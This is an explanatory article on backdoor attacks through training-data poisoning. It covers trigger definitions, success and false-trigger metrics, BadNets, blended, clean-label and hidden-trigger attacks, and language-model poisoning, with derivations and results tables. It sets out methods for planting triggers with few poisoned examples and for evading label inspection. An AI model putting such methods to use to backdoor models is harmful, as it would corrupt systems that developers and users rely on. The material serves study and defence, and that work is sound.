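# Backdoor attacks on machine learning: how poisoned training data plants a trigger, and why it is hard to do reliably

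## What a backdoor is and how its success is measured

A backdoor attack plants a hidden rule in a machine-learning model. The model behaves as its owner expects on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a feature the attacker has chosen, the *trigger*, the model produces a behaviour the attacker has also chosen, the *payload*. A trigger can be a small patch on a photograph, a phrase, or a style of writing. The payload is typically a wrong label or, in a language model, a certain kind of text. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a face-recognition system that identifies anyone wearing black-framed glasses as an administrator.

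Attackers can plant such a rule by *data poisoning*, which means adding or altering some of the examples the model learns from. The technique drew wide attention in 2017, when researchers stamped patterns on images and changed their labels, and researchers have since applied it to language models. For the attack to work reliably, the poisoned examples must escape notice, the trigger must fire when the attacker wants it to and only then, and the rule must survive any later training.

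### Learning from examples

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, such as a photograph, and returns a label y, such as "dog". Its behaviour depends on a long list of numbers called parameters, written θ. To set them, developers collect a *training set* of n inputs with their correct labels, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), and run an algorithm that adjusts θ until the classifier's outputs match the labels.

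The *loss* measures the mismatch. For a classifier that assigns a probability to every label, the usual loss on one example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label: about 0.1 if that probability was 0.9, and about 2.3 if it was 0.1. Writing ℓ for the loss on one example, the training algorithm tries to make the average small:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

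The gradient of the loss L, written ∇L, gives the rate at which L rises as each parameter increases. The algorithm moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where the small number η sets the step size. In practice, it estimates the gradient at each step from a small batch of examples, and it takes many thousands of steps.

This procedure doesn't check why a label is correct. Relying on any input feature that predicts the label lowers the loss, so the gradient steps strengthen that reliance. If every photograph of a horse carried the same photographer's watermark, a model could learn to predict "horse" from the watermark as readily as from the animal. A backdoor trigger works the same way, except that an attacker adds it deliberately.

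### The formal definition

Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, give a definition that fits most work on classifiers. The attacker chooses a *trigger function* τ, which takes an input and returns the same input with the trigger added, and a *target label* t. The attacker also chooses a subset P of the training set D. The size of P divided by the size of D is the *poisoning rate*. The attacker then replaces each example (x, y) in P with (τ(x), t) and leaves the others alone, which yields the poisoned training set

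D′ = (D ∖ P) ∪ {(τ(x), t) : (x, y) ∈ P}

The victim trains on D′ in the normal way. The attack has worked if the resulting model meets two conditions:

f(x) = y for ordinary inputs, and f(τ(x)) = t for inputs with the trigger.

Changing the label to t makes this *dirty-label* poisoning, because the new label is wrong for the picture. In *clean-label* poisoning, the attacker keeps the original label y, so a person who compares the picture and label sees no mismatch. The target can also vary with the true label. Corallo and colleagues include a version in which a fixed mapping sends each class to a different wrong class.

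Neither condition covers inputs that only resemble triggered ones. A model can meet both and still wrongly activate the backdoor on half the pictures that contain something like the trigger, which matters a good deal when measuring the backdoor's success.

### Three attacks that resemble a backdoor

An *adversarial example* is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a model trained on clean data gets it wrong. Gao and colleagues explain that the attacker normally has to compute the alteration for each input, and that it depends on the model under attack, whereas a backdoor attacker can choose any convenient trigger and reuse it on any input. A *universal adversarial patch* is more like a backdoor, because a single pattern fools an unpoisoned model on many inputs. Gao and colleagues call it a "ghost" backdoor, but the attacker cannot choose what the patch looks like, and it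 usually succeeds less often than a planted trigger.

Some poisoning aims only to make a model worse. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies this as an availability attack. In one early case, researchers trained spam filters on spam stuffed with words from legitimate mail, and the filters began to reject legitimate mail. Developers can usually spot such an attack because it lowers the model's ordinary performance figures, which a backdoor leaves almost unchanged.

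*Targeted poisoning* changes the model's answer on one or a few inputs that the attacker has picked in advance. It needs no trigger, so the attacker does not alter the input at test time, but the attack cannot be reused on other inputs. NIST remarks that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both the training data and the test data, since somebody has to put the trigger into the input. This is true of a patch stamped on a picture, but less true of a trigger that ordinary users supply unprompted, such as a topic they ask about.

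### What the attacker controls

*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways to plant a backdoor: poisoning the training data, modifying the training procedure, and directly changing the model's weights (its parameters).

These routes require very different levels of control. Someone who posts pictures or text on the public web may control a few training inputs while other people assign the labels. A contractor who prepares a dataset controls both inputs and labels. A cloud company that trains a model for a customer controls the whole training run. Gao and colleagues rate this the easiest position to attack from, because success rates come close to 100 per cent and the attacker can design the loss so that the model evades known defences. Someone who publishes a trained model for others to download can edit its weights first. Attackers have also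 changed weights in a running computer's memory by exploiting a hardware flaw that flips stored bits.

The attacks described from here on require control of only the data. Corallo and colleagues assume a malicious data provider who alters some examples but doesn't know the model's design or control how the victim trains it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, make a similar assumption for language models, with an attacker who can rewrite a fixed number of training examples. They consider poisoning through the public web practical. An attacker could perhaps also infiltrate the outside contractors who often supply data for later training, but Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied this less. Either way, the attacker gets one attempt and cannot watch the training, adjust the loss or retrain the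 model if the trigger works poorly.

### Three measures and an invented example

*Clean accuracy* is the share of test inputs without the trigger that the model labels correctly. *Attack success rate* is the share of test inputs with the trigger that produce the payload. Researchers have reported both measures since the early work on images. The *false trigger rate* is the share of inputs without the intended trigger that still produce the payload, and papers report it far less consistently.

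A hypothetical training set has 50,000 photographs, with 5,000 in each of ten classes, and one of the classes is "bird". The attacker picks 500 photographs from the other nine classes, puts a small yellow square in the bottom right corner of each and changes the label to "bird". The poisoning rate is 500/50,000, or 1 per cent. The 500 photographs show dogs, ships and other things that aren't birds. The square is the one feature they have in common, so the gradient steps that reduce their loss train the model to associate the square with "bird".

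The test set holds another 10,000 photographs, 1,000 per class. To measure the attack success rate, a tester stamps the yellow square on the 9,000 that show no bird. Bird photographs are left out because a model without a backdoor would also label them "bird". To measure the false trigger rate, the tester runs the model on the same 9,000 photographs twice, once unaltered and once with a round yellow sticker somewhere in the picture that looks a little like the trigger. The tester repeats these tests on a second model, trained on the original data, for comparison.

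| Measure | Test inputs | What counts | Poisoned model | Unpoisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 10,000 untouched | correct label | 9,400 (94.0%) | 9,412 (94.1%) |
| Attack success rate | 9,000 with the yellow square | "bird" | 8,910 (99.0%) | 90 (1.0%) |
| False trigger rate, ordinary inputs | 9,000 untouched | "bird" | 45 (0.5%) | 33 (0.4%) |
| False trigger rate, similar inputs | 9,000 with a yellow sticker | "bird" | 5,400 (60.0%) | 90 (1.0%) |

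This attack scores very well on clean accuracy and attack success rate, even though the model labels 60 per cent of pictures with a yellow sticker as birds. The fault barely affects clean accuracy because yellow spots are rare in the test set. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 photographs contain one and the model mistakes 12 of those for birds. These 12 errors account for the entire difference between 9,412 and 9,400. In a service where one photograph in fifty contains a yellow spot, the model would mislabel 12 in every thousand as birds, which would arouse suspicion.

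Real attacks show the same pattern. In *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) poisoned a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, using a long, innocuous sentence about a cinema visit as the trigger. Clean accuracy was 93.41 per cent, against 93.46 for an unpoisoned model, and the attack succeeded on 95.97 per cent of reviews containing the trigger. They then inserted shortened versions of the sentence, similar to what real reviewers write. Two of these activated the backdoor on 94.41 and 92.65 per cent of reviews, and another on 39.59 per cent. The unpoisoned model assigned the target label to at most 7 per cent of the same inputs.

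Yang and colleagues insert the false triggers into reviews themselves, because too few reviews in a test set contain them naturally. The result therefore depends on which false triggers the tester thinks of, and papers differ in how they test. Souly and colleagues use a string that looks like the trigger and report *near-trigger accuracy*, the share of such inputs on which the model behaves normally. *BackdoorLLM* (2024), a benchmark for language models, reports the attack success rate with and without the trigger. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tests 5,000 general-purpose queries and reports misfires on less than 0.3 per cent of them when the trigger combines two or more words. That figure corresponds to the third row of the table above. It does not cover queries close to the trigger, so it cannot be compared with the rates of Yang and colleagues.

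The attack success rate needs a comparison too. In *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) examined attacks whose trigger is a writing style or sentence structure, and concluded that most of the reported success did not come from the backdoor. Rewriting a sentence in another style can change even an unpoisoned classifier's answer. They propose subtracting an unpoisoned model's rate on the same triggered inputs. In the invented example, this lowers the rate from 99 to 98 percent.

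High clean accuracy shows only that a backdoored model passes the ordinary accuracy test, though *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) treats it as a sign of *stealth*, meaning how well the poisoned data and the trained model pass inspection. Tajalli and colleagues poisoned 0.3 per cent of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, with a simple patch. The model matched the unpoisoned one at 94.7 per cent clean accuracy, and the trigger worked every time. But patch attacks of this type left large traces inside the network. Triggered images formed a separate cluster, and a few components reacted unusually strongly to the trigger.

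### How a language model learns, and who writes the text

A language model assigns probabilities to the next *token*, a word or part of a word, given the text so far. It answers a prompt by choosing one token after another, and the resulting text is a *completion*. Developers train the model in stages, which differ in who or what writes the completions. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict each next token in a very large body of text, so the "labels" are what people wrote on web pages and in documents. In *supervised fine-tuning*, it learns to reproduce given completions to given prompts, written by people or by other models. In *preference training*, following the standard sequence in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model writes several completions to one prompt and people judge which is better. Developers use these judgements to train a *reward model*, which predicts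 the preferred completion. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes a shorter method that skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the judged pairs. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes new completions during training, and each is scored by a reward model or an automatic check, such as comparison with the answer key to a mathematics problem. Training then makes high-scoring completions more probable.

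In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the data for every training stage of one such family of models. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by another 100 billion with a higher share of mathematics and code. The supervised data consisted of complete answers with long written-out reasoning, and the preference data consisted of contrasting pairs. The reinforcement learning data consisted of prompts, and the model wrote the answers itself. Not every developer includes every stage, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training on checkable tasks often leaves out the preference stage.

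An attacker who controls data can therefore specify less of the model's output as training goes on. In pretraining text and supervised examples, the attacker can write out the payload in full. A poisoned prompt for reinforcement learning contains no completion, and *What Broke & Why* points out that this kind of training "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes". The model would have to produce the payload itself before any score could strengthen it.

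## 2017: stamping a trigger on images and changing their labels

Training a large image classifier in 2017 could take weeks on many processors, so companies often paid a cloud provider to do it or downloaded a model that somebody else had trained. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) studied what a dishonest provider could do. In their scenario, the customer chooses the network's architecture, meaning the number, size and type of its layers, and the provider sends back the trained parameters. The customer accepts the model if it is accurate enough on pictures the provider has never seen. The customer would notice if the provider added a second network to detect the trigger, so the original network has to learn to detect it as well as classify images.

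Gu and colleagues achieve this by poisoning the training set. They copy a random share of the training images, stamp and relabel the copies, and train as usual on the originals and copies together. The same handwritten 7 can appear twice, once plain with the label 7 and once with a bright dot and the label 8, so only the dot accounts for the different labels. In the formal definition above, the poisoned examples replace the originals instead.

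### Handwritten digits

Gu and colleagues first tried this on MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They used a convolutional network, which slides small filters across a picture to detect local patterns such as edges. The trigger was either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner. That corner is dark in every original image, so no ordinary digit could set off the backdoor.

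In the *single-target* version, the trigger makes the network read one digit as one other digit. Gu and colleagues tested all 90 possible pairs. The error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the trigger failed on at most 0.09 per cent of the images stamped with it. In the *all-to-all* version, the trigger makes the network read every digit as the next one up. The backdoored network got 0.48 per cent of clean images wrong, against 0.50 per cent for the unpoisoned network, and the trigger failed 0.56 per cent of the time. Some filters in the backdoored network's first layer responded specifically to the trigger.

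The lowest share of poisoned data that Gu and colleagues report is 10 per cent of the training set, which Severi and Oprea (2021) call very large in their lecture notes *Poisoning attacks*. Raising the share made the trigger more reliable but also increased errors on clean images. In some runs, Gu and colleagues also had to adjust the step size and batch size to make the training error converge, which an attacker who controls only the data could not do.

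### Traffic signs, and a model retrained for Sweden

The second experiment used 8,612 images of US traffic signs and a detector that finds signs in a scene and then sorts them into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. Gu and colleagues pasted a yellow square or a picture of a bomb or flower, about the size of a Post-it note, near the bottom of stop signs and relabelled them as speed-limit signs. They do not state the poisoning rate.

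| Per cent | Unpoisoned | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, all signs | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Triggered stop signs labelled as speed limits | not reported | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

Overall accuracy barely changes, but accuracy on speed-limit signs falls by 4 to 12 points. A customer who checked each class separately might well have rejected the bomb model. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled the stop sign as a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence, though this was a single picture.

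In another version of the attack, the trigger makes the network assign a sign to a random wrong class. Accuracy on signs with the yellow square fell to 1.3 per cent. The square also lowered the unpoisoned network's accuracy, from 90 to 82 per cent, so the square itself causes a small part of the drop.

For the last experiment, Gu and colleagues imagined a user who downloads the backdoored US model and adapts it to Swedish signs. In this process, called *transfer learning*, the user keeps the convolutional layers, which detect shapes, and retrains only the final layers on clean Swedish pictures. The adapted model scored 74.9 per cent on clean signs and 61.6 per cent on signs with the trigger, compared with 72.7 and 70.2 per cent for a model adapted from an unpoisoned network. Part of the backdoor survived, but it only made errors more common and no longer produced the attacker's chosen label.

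The paper's abstract gives a larger figure, an average drop of 25 per cent. Gu and colleagues got this by finding the groups of neurons that responded to the trigger and multiplying their input weights by 20 before handing over the model, which someone who can only poison data cannot do. Accuracy then fell to 45.1 per cent on triggered signs and 68.3 per cent on clean signs.

### Why a wrong label teaches the trigger so quickly

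A logistic model with one trigger feature is enough to show the mechanism. Such a model adds up weighted features to get the *log-odds* z of a label, the natural logarithm of the probability that the label applies divided by the probability that it doesn't. The probability is then p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Suppose the target label is "bird" and the ordinary features of a dog photograph give log-odds of −4, so that p is 0.018. Let s be 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is absent, and let w be its weight:

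z = −4 + w·s

w must exceed 4 to flip the answer on a dog image with the trigger. For 95 per cent confidence, z must reach ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, so w must be about 7.

The loss on an example with the label "bird" is −ln p, and its slope with respect to w is −(1 − p)s. Before the model has learned anything about the trigger, w is 0 and the error 1 − p on a mislabelled dog is about 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, so each such example raises w by almost a full step. Clean pictures don't contain the trigger, so s is 0 and they don't change w. The mislabelled dogs also move the weights on ordinary dog features towards "bird", but thousands of correctly labelled dogs move those weights back.

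The wrong label makes the push on w much stronger. On a real bird with log-odds of +4, the error would be only 0.018 and the push about 55 times weaker, so later attacks with correct labels need additional tricks.

The push shrinks as the trigger takes effect, to 0.5 when w reaches 4 and 0.05 when it reaches 7. If the steps are small, the number of times training must present a poisoned example to reach a given w is

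(w + e^(w−4) − e^(−4)) / η

With a step size η of 0.01 and one example per step, w reaches 4 after about 500 presentations, and the model reaches 95 per cent confidence after about 2,600. The 500 poisoned photographs in the invented bird example would change the model's answer in one pass through the data and make the model confident in a little over five. The number of clean examples does not affect the calculation because they do not change w.

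Real networks have millions of parameters and must first form a feature that detects the trigger, but they also learn the trigger early. In *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed a network as it trained on CIFAR-10 images, 10 per cent of them poisoned. The network learned the triggered examples rapidly in the first phase of training, and the trigger acted as a shortcut to the target label. The network also kept information about what those images really showed.

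### Choosing the source and target classes

A single weight is enough when the trigger sends every class to one target t, as in the formal definition above. *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2022) calls this an *all-to-one* attack, as opposed to an all-to-all attack, where f(τ(x)) = y + 1.

*Revealing Perceptible Backdoors, without the Training Set* (2019) points out that an all-to-all attack on K classes amounts to K attacks that share one trigger, each with its own source and target. A linear classifier cannot learn all of these at once. It gives each digit a score, and the trigger adds a fixed bonus bₖ to the score of digit k. Turning 0 into 1 requires b₁ > b₀, turning 1 into 2 requires b₂ > b₁, and so on up to turning 9 into 0, which requires b₀ > b₉. No set of numbers can satisfy all ten conditions. The network has to combine the trigger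 with the digit it recognises, and the 0.56 per cent error rate on MNIST shows that a small convolutional network can do this.

A *source-specific* attack needs such a combination too, because the trigger should work on pictures of one class and do nothing on the rest. If the attacker only stamps the trigger on planes and labels them "horse", the model may well learn to tie "horse" to the trigger alone, and then it will also label a dog with the trigger "horse". The attacker can prevent this by adding *cover examples*, which are pictures from other classes that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. *CASSOCK* (2022) uses a transparent trigger on the planes and an opaque one on the cover examples, which raises the success rate and reduces misfires. Gu and colleagues tested each of their 90 digit pairs only on the source digit, so it is unclear how their trigger affected the other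 eight digits.

Source-specific attacks are also harder to detect. Some defences look for a pattern that overrides everything else in a picture, for instance by laying a suspicious image over clean ones and checking whether the label stays the same. *Demon in the Variant* (2019) found that a source-specific trigger evades such tests because it doesn't dominate pictures of other classes. However, the trigger may limit which source classes the attacker can choose. A flying bird is an inconspicuous trigger in a landscape but not in an underwater scene.

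### A weaker attacker and far fewer examples

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed a much weaker attacker in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. This attacker, perhaps an insider on a data-collection team, knows neither the model nor the training data and can only add a few examples with labels of their choosing. The goal is to make a face-recognition system mistake one person for another. Chen and colleagues used about 600,000 images of 1,283 people to build a network that correctly identified 97.83 per cent of clean test images.

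Their attack with the fewest poisoned images uses one particular photograph as the trigger. The attacker adds five copies of it to the training data, each with slight random noise and labeled with the target person's name. In all ten trials, the model assigned that name to the photograph and to all 20 new noisy copies. This is close to targeted poisoning, since it works only for that photograph and near-duplicates.

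A reusable trigger took more examples. In the *blended* attack, the attacker mixes a pattern k into the whole picture x with strength α:

τ(x) = αk + (1 − α)x

A small α hides the pattern from anyone who inspects the training data. At test time there may be no one inspecting the images, so the attacker can use a larger α. The success rates below are for a random-noise pattern blended into the training images at α = 0.2.

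| Poisoned examples | Test α = 0.1 | Test α = 0.2 | Test α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1.83% | 53.74% | 97.43% |
| 230 | 5.06% | 74.70% | 99.92% |
| 577 | 6.80% | 75.02% | 99.97% |
| 1,154 | 14.17% | 93.15% | 100% |

The logistic model gives a rough idea of why this works. If training at strength 0.2 teaches the model to add 4 to the log-odds, a test at strength 0.5 adds 10 and one at 0.1 adds 2. If the log-odds start at −4, the probability of the target label is 12 per cent at strength 0.1, 50 per cent at 0.2 and over 99 per cent at 0.5.

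Someone standing in front of a camera can't practically blend a pattern into the whole scene, so Chen and colleagues also used accessories as triggers. With medium-sized purple sunglasses added digitally, 57 poisoned examples gave a success rate of around 90 per cent. The attack also worked when they blended the sunglasses in faintly for training and used them at full strength in the test. When they did the same with large black-framed reading glasses, 57 examples gave a success rate of only 7.25 per cent, but with 577 examples every pair they tried exceeded 90 per cent. Chen and colleagues suggest that sunglasses are easier to learn because they cover more of the face.

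The 57 poisoned examples make up only about 0.01 per cent of the whole collection. But the collection has on average fewer than 500 pictures per person, so the poison would make up roughly a tenth of a typical target person's pictures. Chen and colleagues also trained the network on an equal number of pictures of each person in every pass. The poisoned pictures therefore appeared often enough for the model to learn from them, even though a random sample of the data would rarely contain any.

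They ran an early version of the false-trigger test as well. None of the other glasses and patterns they tried produced the target label.

### How success varies with data, model and poisoning rate

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, repeated the basic recipe with simpler models, including logistic regression. They stamped a white square of three by three pixels on images from MNIST and from Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures, and trained on 8,000 images at a time. The attack worked almost everywhere:

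| Attack success rate | MNIST, 5% poison | MNIST, 20% poison | Fashion-MNIST, 5% poison | Fashion-MNIST, 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98.56% | 98.84% | 96.67% | 98.67% |
| Linear support vector machine | 99.61% | 99.56% | 99.28% | 99.39% |
| Random forest | 100% | 100% | 99.22% | 100% |

The drop in clean accuracy varied more. At a 20 per cent poisoning rate, the support vector machine lost 3.3 points on Fashion-MNIST and the random forest lost 0.1.

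Khan and Abusaqer also gave some pictures random wrong labels without adding a trigger. Doing this to 20 per cent of the pictures lowered the logistic model's accuracy on MNIST by 7 points, while adding a trigger and relabelling the same share lowered it by only 0.25 points. This fits the derivation above, because when the wrongly labelled pictures carry a trigger, the model can fit their labels with the trigger's weights and leave its other weights mostly intact.

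The model matters much more when there is less poison or the trigger is fainter. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) works out how strong a trigger must be when the attacker controls a share π of the source class. The trigger's strength, α, is how far it shifts a picture. In a linear model, the weight on the trigger grows in proportion to πα, and a triggered test picture multiplies that weight by α again, so the effect is proportional to πα². An attacker with a hundredth of the poison therefore needs a trigger ten times as strong for the same effect. A model that can learn a new feature for the trigger may respond to the square of its strength, which makes the effect proportional to πα⁴. The same attacker then needs a trigger only about three times as strong.

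Their experiments compare the two kinds of model on two-class problems, here with a weak trigger (α = 1):

| Attack success rate | Fixed features, π = 1% | Fixed features, π = 5% | Learned features, π = 1% | Learned features, π = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | 8% | 12% | 8% | 10% |
| MNIST, 3 or 8 | 15% | 22% | 97% | 99% |
| Fashion-MNIST, pullover or coat | 7% | 10% | 95% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10, ship or bird | 33% | 50% | 53% | 93% |

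Some of the low figures aren't evidence of a backdoor. The fixed-feature model for ships and birds labels only 66 per cent of clean pictures correctly, so it would mislabel about a third of them anyway. Seddik and Seddik suggest that their theory could explain Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor a language model hardly grows with the size of its training data. However, their theory is about a model with one learned feature, which is very different from a language model.

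Large image networks don't always learn the trigger either. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) examined ready-made backdoored models that process a picture as a sequence of patches. With 1 per cent of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded only about 40 to 70 per cent of the time on some models, and lower poisoning rates generally failed. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, reports that results vary widely between repeated runs that poison different random examples. In its comparison of selection methods, the choice of examples mattered at 1 per cent poisoning but made little difference at 10 per cent.

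Object detectors have proved particularly hard to backdoor. In tests on traffic signs with the trigger in random positions, *BadDet+* (2026) found that poisoned data alone could not make detectors reliably overlook an object. Making them mislabel one worked for only two architectures, and only at poisoning rates above 50 per cent. Gu and colleagues had an easier task because they always put the sticker near the bottom of the sign and could adjust the training.

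### Unchecked labels, exact triggers and no further training

The 2017 attacks work only if nobody compares the poisoned pictures with their labels. A faint pattern can hide the trigger, but the picture still shows one person under another's name. A reviewer who checked a random 1,000 of Chen and colleagues' 600,000 images would have about a 9 per cent chance of finding any of the 57 poisoned examples. A reviewer who looked through the target person's pictures instead would find one within the first dozen or so. Chen and colleagues also tested an automatic filter that discards the 5 per cent of images furthest from the average picture. It removed none of the poison from the two attacks they tried, but it doesn't check the labels.

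Most of the tests also added the trigger by software, in the same form as in training. When Chen and colleagues photographed five friends wearing real glasses from five angles, digitally edited examples alone were not enough, and they had to add real photographs to the poison. Even then, 40 poisoned examples with sunglasses gave a perfect success rate for only two of the friends, and 200 were not enough to do so for the other three. Reading glasses were less effective, although after 80 examples at least one of each person's five photographs triggered the backdoor. Later researchers tested physical triggers under more varied conditions.

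Finally, the victim was expected to use the model as delivered or, in the Swedish experiment, to retrain only its last layers. Severi and Oprea expect that training all the layers further would most likely remove the backdoor. *BackdoorBench* found that most defences eliminate the BadNets attack easily. Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, report that the success rates of newer attacks also often drop, from above 99 per cent to near zero, once a defender fine-tunes the model on clean pictures with methods designed to erase backdoors.

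## From 2018: keeping the labels correct and hiding the trigger

Poisoned images with wrong labels are easy to find once somebody checks the labels. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019, first circulated in 2018), Turner, Tsipras and Mądry trained a classifier on 1,024 clean CIFAR-10 images. They then used it to rank by loss a training set of 50,000 images, of which they had poisoned 100. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 poisoned images with visibly wrong labels, while a random sample of 300 would contain fewer than one on average.

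Clean-label poisoning gets around this check. The attacker puts the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class, such as a yellow square on bird photographs labelled "bird". Adding the trigger alone hardly works. When Turner and colleagues put it on 1,250 of a class's 5,000 images, the success rate passed 50 per cent for only one of the ten classes. With wrong labels, 75 images were enough. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Narcissus*, estimate that an attacker using only this method must alter about 70 per cent of the class.

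### How much more slowly the trigger is learned

The logistic model from the previous section shows why. Let a be the log-odds that the ordinary features of a poisoned picture give to the target label. For a dog relabelled as a bird, a was −4. For a real bird it is +4, which makes the first push on the trigger's weight w some 55 times weaker. The gap then widens, because every increase in w makes the model surer of a label it already had right. The number of times training must present a poisoned example before the weight reaches w is

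(w + e^(a+w) − e^a) / η

With the same step size as before, η = 0.01, and 500 poisoned photographs, reaching w = 4 takes:

| Log-odds from ordinary features, a | Presentations | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|
| −4 (wrong label) | 500 | 1 |
| 0 | 5,800 | 12 |
| +2 | 40,000 | 80 |
| +4 (correct label, clear picture) | 293,000 | 586 |

Turner and colleagues' training runs make 100 passes over the training data. The model somewhat exaggerates the difficulty because it treats the ordinary features as fully learned from the first step. A real network needs time to learn them, and the trigger can gain some weight in the meantime.

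The formula suggests that the attacker can either lower a by making the picture harder to recognise or make the trigger stand out more. If the trigger feature has the value k instead of 1, both in training and in use, the number of presentations needed falls by a factor of k². A trigger four times as strong would need 18,000 presentations instead of 293,000. If the attacker instead keeps the trigger faint in the training data and uses it at four times the strength later, as in Chen and colleagues' blended attack, w only has to reach 1, which takes about 9,500 presentations.

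### Making the picture harder to recognise

Turner and colleagues alter the target-class images before adding the trigger. One of their methods uses a generative adversarial network, a model that turns a short list of numbers into a realistic image. The attacker finds the lists that best reproduce a bird and, for example, a frog, then generates an image from the numbers a fifth of the way from the bird's list to the frog's. The new image is blurry but still looks like a bird.

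The other method makes use of adversarial examples. The attacker trains a separate classifier f and looks for the small change to each image that raises its loss the most:

maximise ℓ(f(x′), y) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖x′ − x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. Turner and colleagues set ε to 300, with pixel values running from 0 to 255. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the attacker can change each one by about 5 if all the changes are equal. Such changes usually make other networks misclassify the image too, including the victim's. With 75 altered images, the attack succeeded more than half the time for half of the target classes, and every altered image the researchers inspected still matched its label.

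The adversarially altered images worked better than the blurry ones. Turner and colleagues suggest that a blurry bird has few features of any kind, so the network can fit its label with only a weak link to the trigger, which the clear features of a test image then outweigh. An adversarially altered bird contains features of another class, so the network has to learn a link to the trigger strong enough to override them. The loss on the poisoned images, measured with the trigger removed, stayed high throughout training, so the network was relying mainly on the trigger to fit their labels.

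These methods require images from other classes and a separately trained model. An attacker who used a different dataset and type of network still beat the plain clean-label attack, but by less. Larger changes to the images raise the success rate but make the labels look less plausible. *HaS-Nets* (2020) poisoned a quarter of the target class with the generative method and reached 93 per cent success on CIFAR-10 but only 61 per cent on Fashion-MNIST.

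In all of these attacks, someone who looks closely can still see the trigger. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, keep it out of the training data altogether. Their victim downloads a network trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and retrains only the last layer. The earlier layers stay fixed and turn each picture x into a list of internal features f(x). The attacker pastes the trigger on a picture from the source class, which gives s̃, and then adjusts a target-class picture t into a new picture z:

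minimise ‖f(z) − f(s̃)‖², with no pixel value of z more than 16 away from t

To a person, z looks like t and has the right label. But the last layer receives only f(z), which resembles the features of a source picture with the trigger, so the example is effectively mislabelled for that layer and the log-odds are back near −4. The attacker repeats this with many source pictures and trigger positions so that the backdoor works on new ones.

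Saha and colleagues added 100 such pictures to 800 clean ones of the target class and trained the last layer to tell two classes apart. The trigger covered less than 2 per cent of the picture. Averaged over ten pairs of classes, accuracy on source pictures with the trigger fell from 98.7 to 43.7 per cent, while accuracy on clean pictures was still 98.2 per cent. BadNets, which uses wrong labels and a visible trigger, lowered accuracy on source pictures with the trigger to 42.4 per cent with the same number of poisoned pictures.

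The attacker must know the fixed layers. In a version aimed at an earlier layer, accuracy on triggered pictures rose from 50 per cent when the victim retrained only the last layer to 65 per cent when the victim retrained the last three. The attack also works best on a single source class. With 20 classes, the success rate was 69 per cent for one chosen source class and 31 per cent when the trigger had to work on all of them.

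### The same attacks under common conditions

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) rebuilt both attacks on CIFAR-10 roughly as first published, then changed one condition at a time. They chose classes and images at random and ran 100 trials per setting.

| Success rate, per cent | Label-consistent | Hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the original set-up | 86 | 69 |
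| Ordinary training with normalised, augmented images | 1 | 11 |
| Victim uses ResNet-18, a common network | 80 | 18 |
| Pixel changes limited to 8 out of 255 | 10 | 59 |
| Victim adapts a network trained on other data | 2 | 25 |
| Common benchmark, trained from scratch | 1 | 2.7 |

Augmentation, which developers use routinely, means flipping and cropping the training images at random. It caused the drop from 86 to 1 per cent because Schwarzschild and colleagues put the label-consistent trigger in one corner, where a crop can cut it off and a flip moves it to the other side. Turner and colleagues had already found that augmentation makes a one-corner trigger almost useless, and that repeating the pattern in all four corners fixes this and even raises the success rate. The 1 per cent therefore applies to the simpler version of Turner and colleagues' attack. The other rows are harder to discount,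 and in the common benchmark the attacker could use any patch of five by five pixels.

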